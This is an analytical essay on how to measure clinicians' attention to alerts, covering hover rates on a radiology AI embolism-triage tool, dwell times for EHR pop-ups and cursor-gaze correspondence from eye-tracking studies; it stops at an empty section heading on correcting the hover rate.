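The peak in the middle could also be due to chance. The authors compared acceptance of flags by gender, experience, scan volume and hover group. If there were no real differences and the four comparisons were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.029 or lower about 11% of the time. Two of the four fell below 0.05, which would happen by chance less often than that, so some real difference between radiologists seems likely. That doesn't establish that the peak is real, because neither result remains significant after the usual correction for four comparisons.

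### Figures that do not fit together

The number of notifications is far too high. The 148 radiologists received 702 each on average:

148 × 702 ≈ 103,900 notifications

The AI flagged a clot in 10.66% of the 53,880 scans for which the authors had its predictions:

0.1066 × 53,880 ≈ 5,740 flagged scans

That makes about 18 notifications for every flagged scan. The grey indicators on cleared scans can't account for all the extra notifications, because the hospitals took only 62,915 scans of this type in the whole AI period. The log may contain several notifications for one scan, or results from other kinds of scan or other algorithms. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do not name the vendor they studied, but one vendor, Aidoc, advertises a widget that lists the results of every algorithm, with and without findings.

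This affects what the median hover rate of 32% means. The authors describe it as the rate of hovering over the key image behind a positive flag, but most of the notifications in the denominator cannot be embolism flags from the study's scans. This also affects how much data each radiologist's rate is based on. If the comparison of hover groups uses only positive flags from those scans, its 153 radiologists had an average of about 38 flags each, rather than 702.

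The average hover rate also differs, at 33.9% in the descriptive figures and 24.1% in the comparison of hover groups. The five extra radiologists in the second sample can't explain the gap, because even if none of them ever hovered, the average would fall only to about 33%. The top quarter of radiologists all have rates of at least 45.2% in the descriptive figures but average 44.5% in the comparison.

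A different denominator or the signature cut-off could explain this discrepancy. The authors say that the group comparison counts only hovers made before the report was signed, but they don't state this rule for the descriptive figures. If the cut-off were the whole explanation, almost three in ten of the hovered alerts would have received their first hover after signing. The discrepancy also makes "moderate engagement" hard to interpret, because the third group's hover rate of 26% is above the average in one set of figures and below the median in the other.

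The paper's time savings also need careful interpretation. On flagged scans, radiologists took an average of 30.1 minutes to finish the report when they hovered and 52.1 minutes when they did not. When the authors compared each radiologist's hovered and unhovered alerts, the average saving was 25.7 minutes, but the median was 1.4 minutes. At least a quarter of radiologists took three or more minutes longer when they hovered. A few very long delays must be producing the large average.

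Those delays may have little to do with the preview. If a radiologist is called away to a procedure for an hour just after an alert arrives, the log shows a slow report with no hover during that time. A better comparison would not let radiologists choose whether to see the AI result. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (2023), Shin, Han and colleagues made such a comparison for chest X-rays. They set the image archive to hide the AI results in September and November 2021 and show them in October and December. They took reading times from the archive's log and excluded any over 51 seconds because an interruption could have caused them.

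The small median saving fits better with another result on embolism. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) covers a talk by Michelle Li of Yale University, whose team found that AI triage improved neither turnaround time nor length of stay for these patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham also works at Yale, so the two studies may share some data.

### How precise is one radiologist's hover rate?

The authors give no margin of error for individual hover rates. A radiologist's alerts are a limited sample of their behavior, and the margin depends heavily on how many they received. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well for small samples, gives a range of plausible true rates:

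(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed hover rate, n is the number of alerts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table applies the formula to three invented radiologists who each hovered over 20% of their alerts.

| Alerts | Hovered over | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 4% to 62% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| 500 | 100 | 20% | 17% to 24% |

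With 5 alerts, the interval contains the averages of all four hover groups, so the radiologist could belong in any of them. With 50 alerts, it still contains the averages of the second and third groups. With 500, it contains only one group's average. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the formula treats alerts as independent and a radiologist may ignore a run of them on one busy shift.

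A quarter of the 148 radiologists received 31 notifications or fewer. A radiologist who hovered over 10 of 31 would have a hover rate with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 50%, which is wider than the range of hover rates covering the middle half of the group.

Agreement rates have the same weakness, which is clearest among the least busy radiologists. The 44 with the lowest volume read 300 scans between them. At the overall flag rate, about 32 of those scans would have been flagged, or 0.7 per radiologist. At least 12 of the 44 would then have had no flagged scans, and so no agreement rate to average. A radiologist with one flagged scan has an agreement rate of either 0% or 100%, and that scan counts as much in the study's averages as the entire record of one of the 42 busiest radiologists, who had about 105 flags each.

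This noise would not by itself create a peak in the middle. Random errors in the hover rates put some radiologists in the wrong group, which tends to shrink real differences between groups. Low-volume radiologists also accepted flags about as often as everyone else, 84.1% against 83.7% for the busiest. But the noise makes the group averages unstable, so a few radiologists with only one flag each could noticeably shift their group's average.

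It can also exaggerate how much radiologists differ. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that some radiologists still rejected half of their flags in the fifth year, while the median radiologist rejected none. If all radiologists were alike, each with four flags in a year and a 16% chance of rejecting any one of them, about half would reject none and 12% would reject at least two. Many radiologists had more than four flags, but enough had so few that part of the reported spread is probably luck.

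One way to reduce the noise is to weight radiologists by the number of scans they read. When the AI found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one anyway in 2.8% of cases if each radiologist counts equally, and in 1.8% if each scan does. But the 42 busiest radiologists read 77% of the scans, so a weighted result would mostly describe them.

A multilevel model is a better compromise. It estimates each radiologist's rate from their own alerts and from the group's average, and relies more on the group when the radiologist has few alerts. A simple version adds some imaginary alerts at the average rate to everyone's record. Suppose the average hover rate is 24% and the model adds 20 imaginary alerts, 4.8 of them hovered over. A radiologist who hovered over their only alert moves from 100% to 28%:

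(1 + 4.8) ÷ (1 + 20) ≈ 28%

A colleague who hovered over 250 of 500 alerts barely moves, from 50% to 49%:

(250 + 4.8) ÷ (500 + 20) = 49%

In practice, the model would estimate the number of imaginary alerts from how much radiologists really vary. It could also include the site, the year and the software version, and treat the hover rate as continuous, so that one extra hover would not move a radiologist into a different group.

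### Agreement and correct diagnosis

The study's firmest result about engagement is that the typical radiologist signed most reports without a logged hover over the alert, whichever version of the hover rate is used. The evidence linking hovering to agreement is weaker, and agreement is a poor measure of whether a diagnosis was right.

Suppose 85 of every 100 flags mark a real clot. A perfect reader would accept those 85. A radiologist who accepts 91, like the third group, must be accepting at least six false flags, and one who accepts 81, like the lowest and highest groups, must be rejecting at least four real clots. The group with the highest agreement could therefore be the most accurate or the most deferential. Independent experts would have to review the disputed scans to find out which. DOTmed reports that in one such review of embolism scans, the experts sided with the radiologist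 on 85.6% of the flags the radiologist had rejected.

The authors had no expert review of their own, so they looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. Of the 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had a second scan in that time. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan, both the radiologist and the AI found none on 54.2% of second scans. When only the AI had flagged one, both found none on 65.4% and both found a clot on 30.8%. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 48 and 26 patients, respectively.

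Blood thinners may have cleared a clot between scans, so a clean second scan does not show that the first diagnosis was wrong. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36.1% of second scans. The patients who came back were also unusual, because a doctor had some reason to scan them again.

The hover analysis is also limited because it compares different radiologists, and the pattern between people can be the reverse of the pattern within each person. Suppose two radiologists each receive 100 flags. The first hovers over 10 and accepts all 10, then accepts 80 of the other 90. The second hovers over 40 and accepts 36, then accepts 44 of the other 60. The radiologist who hovers more accepts fewer flags overall (80 versus 90), yet both accept a larger share of the flags they hovered over than of the others. A reader who saw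 only each radiologist's overall hover and acceptance rates might conclude that looking at the preview makes radiologists skeptical.

Some newer systems directly ask readers for their opinion of the AI's output. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software in which a reader can rate any AI result while reviewing it. A negative rating opens a short questionnaire asking why, and the hospital re-examines a model if its approval rate falls below a set threshold. An explicit rejection with a reason is much easier to interpret than a missing hover. But readers choose which results to rate, so the approval rate may mostly reflect the results that annoyed or impressed them.

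Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered rollout, and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists, to estimate the AI's effect on diagnostic skill and patients' health. That should give better evidence on whether having the AI helps, but neither this design nor a randomized rollout would isolate the effect of looking at the AI's output. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, a trial covering 243 stroke patients, found that introducing AI detection software made clot-removal treatment start 11 minutes earlier, but that result is for the software as a whole. To find out whether opening the preview changes a diagnosis, researchers would have to vary the preview itself, for instance by keeping every orange alert but removing the image and heat map from a random half of them.

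## Timing how long an alert stays open

Researchers who study pop-ups in electronic health records have better timing data than the embolism study, whose log recorded every hover as one minute. They measure alert dwell time to the second or even the tenth of a second. Dwell time is easy to compute from a log but harder to interpret, because the clinician may be reading the text, looking for the right button or talking to a nurse while the alert is open.

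### Where the clock starts and stops

McDaniel and colleagues introduced the measure in *Alert dwell time* (2016). They timed each alert from when the software generated the pop-up to when the clinician dismissed it. For 25,965 warnings about drug interactions (drugs that may be harmful in combination), the median time was 8 seconds, and times ranged from 1 second to 4,913 seconds (almost 82 minutes).

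A later paper, *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), describes the sample as over 100,000 alerts from three years at a children's hospital. This larger number may include alerts that McDaniel and colleagues collected but did not time. Both papers report a median of 8 seconds. Baysari and colleagues add that clinicians took a median of 7 seconds over the more frequent alerts and 11 seconds over those that appeared only once.

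Other studies start timing at a different point. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* timed inbox messages from the moment a doctor opened them. Doctors opened 245 of the 616 messages more than a day after delivery, so timing from delivery would have given each of those a dwell time of over 24 hours. The stopping point matters too. When doctors went straight from the message to the patient's record, they spent a median of 64 seconds on that patient in the next five minutes, counting both the message and the record. Stopping the timer when the message closes leaves out the time in the record, which is probably the more useful part.

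Some studies add up the time an alert stays open over several appearances. Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, studied pop-ups that reminded staff at seven cancer clinics to ask patients about smoking. If someone postponed the alert, it came back after ten minutes or when they reopened the chart. Staff spent an average of 53 seconds per patient encounter completing the alert and 52 seconds postponing it. For a second alert, which prompted clinicians to discuss treatment, postponing took longer than completing (67 seconds against 50). These totals can cover several appearances of the same alert, so they are not comparable with the 8 seconds that McDaniel and colleagues found for a single box.

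Even for a single box, the start event matters when times are short. Suppose the log starts timing when the server generates an alert, half a second before it appears on the screen. That half second is about 6% of a logged dwell time of 8 seconds, which hardly matters, but it is 25% of a logged time of 2 seconds, leaving only 1.5 seconds in which anyone could have read the alert.

### Seventeen months of pop-ups at Duke

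Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1,226,644 pop-up alerts shown to 3,796 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners at the Duke University Health System between June 2015 and November 2016. The log recorded times in tenths of a second. They excluded any alert that stayed open for more than 10 minutes, since the clinician had probably turned to something else.

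The median alert stayed open for 2.4 seconds for inpatients and 3.6 seconds for outpatients. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under 3 seconds. Elias and colleagues left out drug-interaction warnings because Duke's system could not time them accurately, whereas McDaniel and colleagues timed only those warnings. The difference between these figures and the earlier median of 8 seconds therefore does not show that clinicians had stopped reading.

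The percentages of alerts under each cut-off are probably less exact than the reporting in tenths of a second suggests. The quartiles show that a quarter of outpatient alerts stayed open for 2.9 seconds or less, yet 38.8% closed in under 3 seconds. About 14% of all outpatient alerts would therefore have closed within roughly the same tenth of a second. Rounding could explain some of this.

Most clinicians spent little time on alerts. The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month, and the median monthly time was 49 seconds for inpatient alerts and 28 seconds for outpatient ones. Elias and colleagues conclude that time is unlikely to be the cause of alert fatigue and that the interruption itself may matter more. But the busiest 5% of clinicians received 41% of all alerts, about 169 each per month, and spent 13 minutes a month on them.

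Khan and Schnipper's 2026 discussion of alert burden may use the Duke data. It cites an academic health system with 53,106 alerts a month, and the Duke study counted 53,103 inpatient alerts a month. Khan and Schnipper give a time of 71 hours a month, compared with 59 in the Duke data, but the alert counts are so close that they probably have the same origin. If so, the 2026 paper relies on records of clinicians' clicks from 2015 and 2016.

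### Reading the box and closing the box

Some of Duke's pop-ups closed with one click, while others required the clinician to type a reply or choose one from a menu.

| How the clinician closed the alert | Inpatient median (middle half) | Outpatient median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | 2.2 s (1.6 to 3.2) | 3.5 s (2.2 to 4.5) |
| Cancelled or exited it | 2.5 s (2.1 to 3.9) | 3.1 s (2.9 to 5.6) |
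| Modified an order | 3.1 s (2.9 to 6.5) | 3.4 s (2.8 to 7.1) |
| Typed a reply or chose one from a menu | 7.1 s (4.2 to 15.0) | 6.0 s (4.7 to 12.3) |

Inpatient alerts stayed open almost 5 seconds longer when clinicians typed a reply or chose one from a menu than when they accepted the alert. Most of that extra time was probably spent replying, since even a clinician who reads nothing has to find a menu option or type a few letters before the box will close. Elias and colleagues suggest requiring several steps for critical alerts, which may increase the time clinicians spend thinking about the question. But extra steps would lengthen the dwell time even if they made nobody think harder, so a hospital that tried this would need another measure of whether it worked.

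Patient safety alerts, such as a warning against giving contrast dye to someone with poor kidney function, stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, against 2.6 seconds for the other alerts, which concerned missing data, billing and forgotten tasks. Clinicians may well have paid more attention to the warnings that mattered more, but Elias and colleagues point out that safety alerts were also more likely to require a typed reply or a changed order. Safety alerts were also less familiar, since they made up 59 of the 75 different alerts in the study but only about 4% of all pop-ups. A fairer comparison would use safety and billing alerts of similar length that close with the same click.

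Accepting an alert took 2.2 seconds in the hospital and 3.5 seconds in the clinic. This difference is harder to attribute to the work of closing the alert, because both settings required a single click. The extra 1.3 seconds could be reading time, but it could also come from a different mix of alerts or from doctors glancing at a pop-up while talking to a patient.

Duke also introduced a new outpatient alert during the study, for patients with uncontrolled blood pressure. Clinicians had to acknowledge the reading and pick an explanation or a planned response. The median dwell time was 10 seconds for the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third and stayed there. The required response did not change, so a simpler task can't explain the fall. Clinicians may have stopped reading the text, or they may have learned where their usual answer was in the menu. Six seconds was also the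 median for all outpatient alerts with a typed or menu reply, which suggests that clinicians were reading little of the new alert by then.

### Checking dwell time against reading speed

One way to test whether clinicians read an alert is to compare its dwell time with the time the text would take to read. One of Duke's most common pop-ups warned that nobody had entered a dosing weight for the patient, explained that the ordering software might therefore give poor dosing support, and asked for the weight. It was 36 words long. Adults read English silently at about 238 words a minute, so the alert should take about 9 seconds:

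36 ÷ 238 × 60 ≈ 9.1 seconds

This alert was in a category of prompts about missing data, which had a median inpatient dwell time of 2.1 seconds. A clinician would have to read over 1,000 words a minute to finish all 36 words in that time, which also had to include finding and clicking a button.

The median covers all seven alerts in the category, and some were much shorter than the dosing-weight alert. One was a seven-word notice that nobody had designated a follow-up provider, which takes less than 2 seconds to read. The dosing-weight alert may have stayed open longer than that one, but three quarters of the inpatient alerts in the category closed within 3.2 seconds. Unless the dosing-weight alert was a small part of the category, many clinicians must have closed it long before they could have finished reading it.

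Closing an alert quickly does not show that a clinician missed the message. At a normal reading speed, a clinician can read about eight words in 2.1 seconds, and the first eight words of this alert, "A dosing weight has not been entered for", are enough to identify the problem. A clinician who has seen the alert many times may recognize it from its layout and close it on purpose, perhaps because a nurse is about to weigh the patient. Elias and colleagues accept that clinicians may recognize an alert and choose a response within 3 seconds, although they think habit accounts for many of the alerts closed in under 2 seconds.

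Researchers could separate recognition from inattention by changing a familiar alert, for example by replacing a standard sentence with a detail about the patient, and checking whether clinicians act on it. Someone who closes the alert on sight will miss the new detail, however well they know the old text.

*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* recommends that designers use fewer words and make the key text easier to see when viewing times are very short. If most people view an alert for only 2 seconds, for example, the request for a dosing weight should be in the first eight words.

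### Habit and the one-second dismissal

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, used dwell times to look for habit directly. They followed a single alert at a hospital campus in Singapore from its introduction in March 2017 to December 2018. The alert concerned patients who had had a urinary catheter for a long time, which raises the risk of infection. It prompted the doctor to order the catheter's removal or give a reason for keeping it. The doctor could also dismiss the alert, but it would then return every time a doctor opened the patient's record.

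The 1,152 physicians received 66,049 of these alerts, about 35 per patient, and dismissed 91% of them. The researchers counted how many dismissals came within one, two and three seconds. The table also gives each count as a share of dismissed alerts only.

| Dismissed within | Number | Share of all alerts | Share of dismissed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8,750 | 13.2% | 14.5% |
| 2 seconds | 37,546 | 56.8% | 62.3% |
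| 3 seconds | 47,890 | 72.5% | 79.5% |

Wang and colleagues chose a one-second cut-off because a doctor was unlikely to have taken in an alert's content in that time. Their results held up with longer cut-offs, but the share of alerts counted as dismissed unread rose from about one in eight at one second to nearly three in four at three seconds. One second is barely enough to find the button, so dismissals that fast probably involved no reading. In two or three seconds, though, a doctor could recognize an alert they had already seen several times for the same patient.

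The average response time also fell, from 5.9 seconds at a physician's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the 60th. However, the two averages come from different groups, because physicians received 57 alerts each on average and many never reached a 60th. Those who did saw catheter patients often, and they may have been quicker from the start.

To measure habit, Wang and colleagues gave each physician a score that starts at zero and changes after every alert:

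new score = old score + α × (action − old score)

The action is 1 for a dismissal and 0 for anything else, and α sets how fast the habit forms. The values tested were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. With α at 0.1, a physician's first dismissal raises the score to 0.1 and the second to 0.19. After ten dismissals in a row it is 0.65, and acting on the eleventh alert brings it down to 0.59.

When a physician's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α. The odds of dismissing it within one second were 36% to 51% higher. The authors compared each physician's alerts with that physician's other alerts, so a lasting difference between hasty and careful doctors can't explain this. They found the pattern at every rank from intern to attending.

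The score is a running average of past dismissals, and a run of dismissals can have causes other than habit. For example, a doctor may decide on the first day that a patient needs a catheter for three weeks but never fill in the reason. The alert then returns each time the doctor opens the record, and the score rises with each dismissal, even though the doctor considered the question properly at the start. The study adjusted for the number of alerts each doctor received about each patient, but this solves only part of the problem.

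Wang and colleagues' evidence on timing is also weaker than their evidence on dismissal. When they compared alerts handled by the same physician, response times fell as the score rose, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. Habit is still a plausible explanation for many of the fastest clicks, though they acknowledge that their data show an association and can't isolate habit as the cause.

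### Long times, idle time and the choice of average

Very long dwell times cause a different problem. An alert can't close in less than zero seconds, but it can stay open for an hour if the clinician walks away. Dwell times are therefore skewed, with most values bunched at the short end and a few very large ones. Suppose 99 alerts stay open for 8 seconds each and one stays open for 4,913 seconds, the longest time that McDaniel and colleagues recorded. The mean is:

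(99 × 8 + 4,913) ÷ 100 ≈ 57 seconds

The median is still 8 seconds. Duke's data have the same shape even without the alerts that stayed open for more than 10 minutes. Clinicians spent 3,524 minutes a month on 53,103 inpatient alerts:

3,524 × 60 ÷ 53,103 ≈ 4.0 seconds

This mean is well above the median of 2.4 seconds. For outpatient alerts, the mean was 7.1 seconds and the median 3.6.

A hospital that wants to know how much staff time its alerts take up needs the mean, because long times add to the total. The median better describes a typical response, but it can hide a minority who read carefully. If 60 of 100 clinicians close an alert in 2 seconds and the other 40 study it for 15, the median is 2 seconds, the same as if nobody had studied it. Publishing the quartiles and the share of alerts below several cut-off times also helps.

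Researchers handle idle time by setting an upper limit, which varies widely between studies. Elias and colleagues dropped alerts that stayed open for more than 10 minutes. The inbox study included only the first 5 minutes after a doctor opened a message. Shin, Han and colleagues, who timed the reading of chest X-rays, excluded anything over 51 seconds. A limit should suit the task, and 10 minutes is long for a box that most people close in 3 seconds. An alert left open during a 9-minute phone call would fall within that limit. Added to 99 alerts of 2.4 seconds each, it would more than triple the mean, to 7.8 seconds.

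A strict limit can exclude alerts that clinicians acted on. If a doctor sees a warning about a blood thinner and leaves the box open during a 12-minute call to the anesthesiologist, Duke's rule would remove that alert, even though the doctor responded well. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting how many alerts they removed and repeating the analysis with several limits. Changing the limit usually barely affects the median but may change the mean a lot. Researchers can also check audit logs, since activity under the same login on another patient's record is a good sign that the clinician had moved on from the alert.

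### Comparing the log with what people do

Nobody checked the dwell times in the Duke, Singapore and tobacco studies against an observer's stopwatch or a video of the screen. The inbox study came closest, but its trial run with simulated patients confirmed only what the log codes meant. It did not test how well display time matched the time doctors spent reading.

Chen and colleagues note that their log did not record events away from the computer, such as a conversation with the patient or a ringing pager. Such events could account for much of the dwell time in their setting, because the alert prompted staff to talk with the patient. A nurse who opens the box, asks the patient about smoking and records the answer might take 53 seconds but look at the screen for only ten. The log cannot distinguish this nurse from one who spent the 53 seconds on something unrelated.

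Direct observation gives some support for treating short dwell times as a sign that clinicians skipped the text. Baysari and colleagues describe earlier work in which they followed hospital doctors on ward rounds. About half of the medication orders set off at least one alert, and the doctors overrode most of the alerts and rarely read them. This is consistent with the dwell times at Duke and in Singapore, but it comes from other hospitals and other alerts. For a proper comparison, researchers would need to film the screen and the clinician during ordinary work and match each recording to its log entry. Logged times may well be fairly accurate for boxes that close in a few seconds and poor for those that stay open for a minute, since interruptions are more likely over a longer time.

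### Dwell time in recent research

Dwell time has not become a standard measure of alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that the most common measures were the number of alerts, the override rate and the acceptance rate. The reviews that list a measure of time include one from 2011 and one from 2018. Only one review gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

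Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A falling dwell time does not meet that definition, because a clinician can become faster without becoming less accurate. But it could help explain a fall in appropriate responses. If clinicians start to make more mistakes with an alert just as they begin closing it in one second instead of six, they have probably stopped reading it. If they make more mistakes while taking as long as before, the alert's wording or the rule behind it is a more likely cause.

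Records in recent radiology research often lack the detail needed to measure dwell time. Thompson and colleagues had no opening times for exams, so they had no starting point for the measurement. The embolism study's durations were in whole minutes, which would be too coarse for pop-ups that close in seconds.

### Why the measure suits AI results poorly

The main problem with timing AI results in radiology is that the radiologist may not close the alert, and better time stamps would not solve this. A clinician closes an interruptive pop-up, but a radiologist can leave the orange embolism alert on screen until the report is finished. If the software removes the alert when the radiologist signs, the dwell time is the time from the alert's arrival to the signature.

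In the invented log of one scan, that would give a dwell time of almost 13 minutes for an alert on which the cursor rested for 2 seconds. The radiologist presumably spent nearly all of that time on the scan and the report. A researcher applying Duke's 10-minute limit would delete the case as idle time, even though the radiologist had worked without a break.

Health records have the same problem with alerts that don't interrupt. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* found that such alerts stayed on display for a median of three days, and some for as long as a month. A display time of 13 minutes is more misleading than one of three days because it is short enough that it could be mistaken for time spent reading the alert.

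Dwell time could also consistently overstate attention to alerts on difficult scans, because those scans take longer to read and their alerts stay on screen longer. Researchers who compared dwell times with disagreement might find that radiologists reject the AI more often after a long "look" at the alert, even if the difficulty of the scan explained both. A slow reader would also seem more attentive to the AI than a fast one, because the alert stays open while they read the scan.

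The reading-speed check is little help here either, because an orange box with a picture of a suspected clot contains hardly any text. A radiologist may take in the color and the position of the heat map in well under a second, and a good design should produce short looks like this.

Dwell time can still work for the parts of an AI tool that open and close. If a radiologist opens the preview in its own window and then closes it, the log records two events that the radiologist caused, and the time between them at least sets an upper limit on how long they studied the picture in that window. Dwell time can also work for software that compares a dictated report with the AI's findings. If the software shows a box when the two disagree and the radiologist has to close it before signing, the box's dwell time means much the same as dwell time did at Duke. A radiologist who closes the box in one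 second has almost certainly not gone back to the scan to check.

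## Testing whether the cursor shows where a clinician looked

Unlike dwell time, a hover on an AI alert usually requires someone to move the mouse. But it shows where the cursor was, and researchers want to know where the clinician looked. In studies that recorded both, people were often looking several centimeters away from the cursor. No published study seems to have compared hovers on an AI alert with eye movements, so nobody knows how accurate the hover rate is, but we can calculate how far off it could be.

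### False hovers and missed looks

A false hover is a logged hover on an alert that the clinician did not look at. The cursor may only be passing over the alert, or a radiologist may move it off the scan to get a clear view and happen to leave it on the alert. In a clinic, the doctor may have turned to the patient while the cursor stayed on the alert. *Clinicians' Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters* describes research with wearable eye trackers in which clinicians repeatedly moved their gaze between the patient and the health record.

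A missed look is the opposite error, in which the clinician looks at the alert without moving the mouse to it. This can easily happen with the orange alert that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe, because a radiologist who notices the color, perhaps from the corner of an eye, already has the AI's yes-or-no answer and lacks only the location. "Looked at" can therefore mean noticing the alert or examining its preview, and hover records probably miss noticing far more often than examining.

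### Eye and cursor in web search

The most detailed evidence on when the cursor follows the eyes comes from research on web search. In *User See, User Point*, Huang, White and Buscher (2012) recorded 36 people in a laboratory as they worked through 32 search tasks, such as finding the side effects of ibuprofen. An eye tracker used a camera to estimate where each person was looking about every 20 milliseconds. The researchers sorted the cursor's behavior into several types and measured how far the cursor was from the gaze in each.

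| What the cursor was doing | Share of time | Median distance from gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Staying still for at least a second | 58.8% | 233 pixels (6.2 cm) |
| Moving while the person examined the page | 32.9% | 167 pixels (4.4 cm) |
| Following a line of text | 2.5% | 150 pixels (4.0 cm) |
| Moving in the last second before a click | 5.7% | 77 pixels (2.0 cm) |
| Clicking | An instant | 74 pixels (2.0 cm) |

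The cursor showed fairly well where people were looking around the time of a click, but poorly when it was still, which was most of the time. Huang and colleagues warn that when a cursor rests on one spot for a long time, the person's attention is probably elsewhere. Raising the minimum hover time from half a second to two seconds would remove most accidental crossings but keep all the hovers from parked cursors, which would then make up a larger share of those remaining.

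The cursor also lagged behind the gaze, matching it best after an average delay of about 700 milliseconds, and nobody in the study moved the cursor first. A person can therefore look at an alert and look away before the cursor gets there.

How people used the cursor depended more on individual habits than on the task. The average distance between cursor and gaze ranged from about 130 pixels for some people to about 280 for others. One person's cursor was still for 29% of the time and another's for 79%. Neither age nor gender significantly explained the differences in distance, in the statistical sense.

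Huang and colleagues then tried to predict the gaze from the cursor's position, how long it had been still, how long the page had been open and where the cursor went next. This reduced the typical error from 237 to 181 pixels. The remaining error is almost 5 centimeters on their monitor, still too large to tell whether someone was looking at a small alert or at something beside it.

### Pathologists reading digital slides

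*Mouse cursor movement and eye tracking data as an indicator of pathologists' attention* (Raghunath, Braxton and colleagues, 2012) examines a task closer to radiology. Seven pathologists, three of them residents, each diagnosed ten digital slides of breast tissue while the researchers recorded their eye and mouse movements. The pathologists did not know the mouse was being recorded, so they had no reason to change how they moved it.

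The median distance between gaze and cursor was 293 pixels, or about 8.6 centimeters. That is farther than the median for an idle cursor in the web-search study, although the pathologists had a somewhat larger monitor and an image that filled it. The correlation between cursor and gaze was 0.33 horizontally and 0.21 vertically. Squared, these figures mean that the cursor's position accounted for about 11% of the horizontal variation in gaze and 4% of the vertical. (The paper's discussion section once gives correlations of 0.37 and 0.27, which would make the shares 14% and 7%.) Allowing for a delay between eye and hand did not improve the match.

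Raghunath and colleagues call the relationship moderate and think that cursor data could be useful in large studies. They suggest that the cursor and gaze may be in different places because a pathologist leaves the cursor on a suspicious area as a bookmark while looking elsewhere, or holds it slightly to one side to avoid covering the tissue. However, the viewer zoomed in around the cursor, so pathologists had a reason to keep it near whatever they wanted to examine, which clinicians reading an AI alert don't have.

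Neither study shows how accurate a hover rate is, however, because both compared eye and cursor from moment to moment. A hover rate is the share of alerts that the cursor reached at least once before the clinician signed. Suppose a radiologist's cursor is far from their gaze for 95% of a reading session but visits every alert they examine. The moment-to-moment correlation would be poor, but the log would still record a hover for every examined alert.

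### Newer work in health records and radiology

Newer studies have come close to comparing clinicians' gaze with their hovers. In *Leveraging eye-tracking and standardized patients to evaluate usability*, Watterson, Hoffins and colleagues (2024) gave eye-tracking glasses to three prescribers and two pharmacists, who used a simulated health record to review a patient's medications. The record showed information about filled prescriptions in hover displays on the main page and in detailed pages behind a link. The five clinicians fixated on the hover displays 1,011 times, for almost nine minutes in total, and on the detailed pages 25 times, for 12 seconds. The researchers did not compare the fixations with a log of hovers, so the results can't show how many hovers were false.

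If a vendor hid the preview image until the cursor reached the alert, every look at the preview would leave a hover in the log. *MouseView.js* describes a more extreme version for online experiments, which blurs the whole display except for a window around the cursor. The method gave results similar to eye tracking when people explored a display deliberately, but it failed to detect attention that something captured by reflex. An orange alert is meant to capture attention that way, so even with a hidden preview, a radiologist's glance would not be logged if they noticed only the color. Hiding the preview would also add a mouse movement each time, so some radiologists might stop looking at previews.

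Other researchers assume that the mouse shows attention. In *Following the Diagnostic Trace*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded one radiologist's mouse movements over 1,000 chest X-rays and used the places where the cursor lingered to train an AI to detect tuberculosis. Their eye-tracking data came from different X-rays, so they did not compare the two. Using the radiologist's mouse traces instead of randomly placed attention raised accuracy only from 90.85% to 91.32%, or by about 10 of the 2,200 test images. Using gaze data instead of random attention, on a set of X-rays for collapsed lungs, raised accuracy from 82.4% to 86.0%. The diseases and images differ, so this is weak evidence that gaze carries more information than the mouse, but it gives no reason to treat them as interchangeable.

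### Why radiology may be different

Web searchers usually want to click on something, and the cursor is closest to where they are looking around the time of a click. But a radiologist can get what they need from an alert without clicking on it.

Scrolling can also keep the cursor from following the eyes. *XGLASS* (2026), which compares gaze on CT scans with gaze on chest X-rays, notes that CT readers often fix their eyes on one region and scroll through neighboring slices. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* (Ba, Shams and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research that divided CT readers into "drillers" and "scanners" by how their eyes moved across the image. A driller stays on one area while moving through the slices, and with a scroll wheel the cursor can remain still the whole time. In many viewers, the wheel scrolls only the image under the cursor, so the radiologist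 has to keep the cursor on the scan. The cursor would then rest less often on an alert the radiologist isn't looking at, but the radiologist would more often look at an alert without hovering over it.

Dictation has a less predictable effect. A radiologist holding a microphone in one hand may leave the mouse alone for minutes while checking the draft on another screen. The log then records one long false hover if the cursor was left on the alert, or misses any glance at the alert if the cursor was left on the scan.

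With several screens, hovers may be rarer but more reliable signs that a clinician looked. Glancing at an alert on a side monitor takes much less effort than moving the cursor to it, so radiologists may often look without hovering. But when they do move the cursor there, they probably do so on purpose. The web-search and pathology results don't show how these effects balance out, because each participant viewed a single small monitor.

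### Correcting the hover rate

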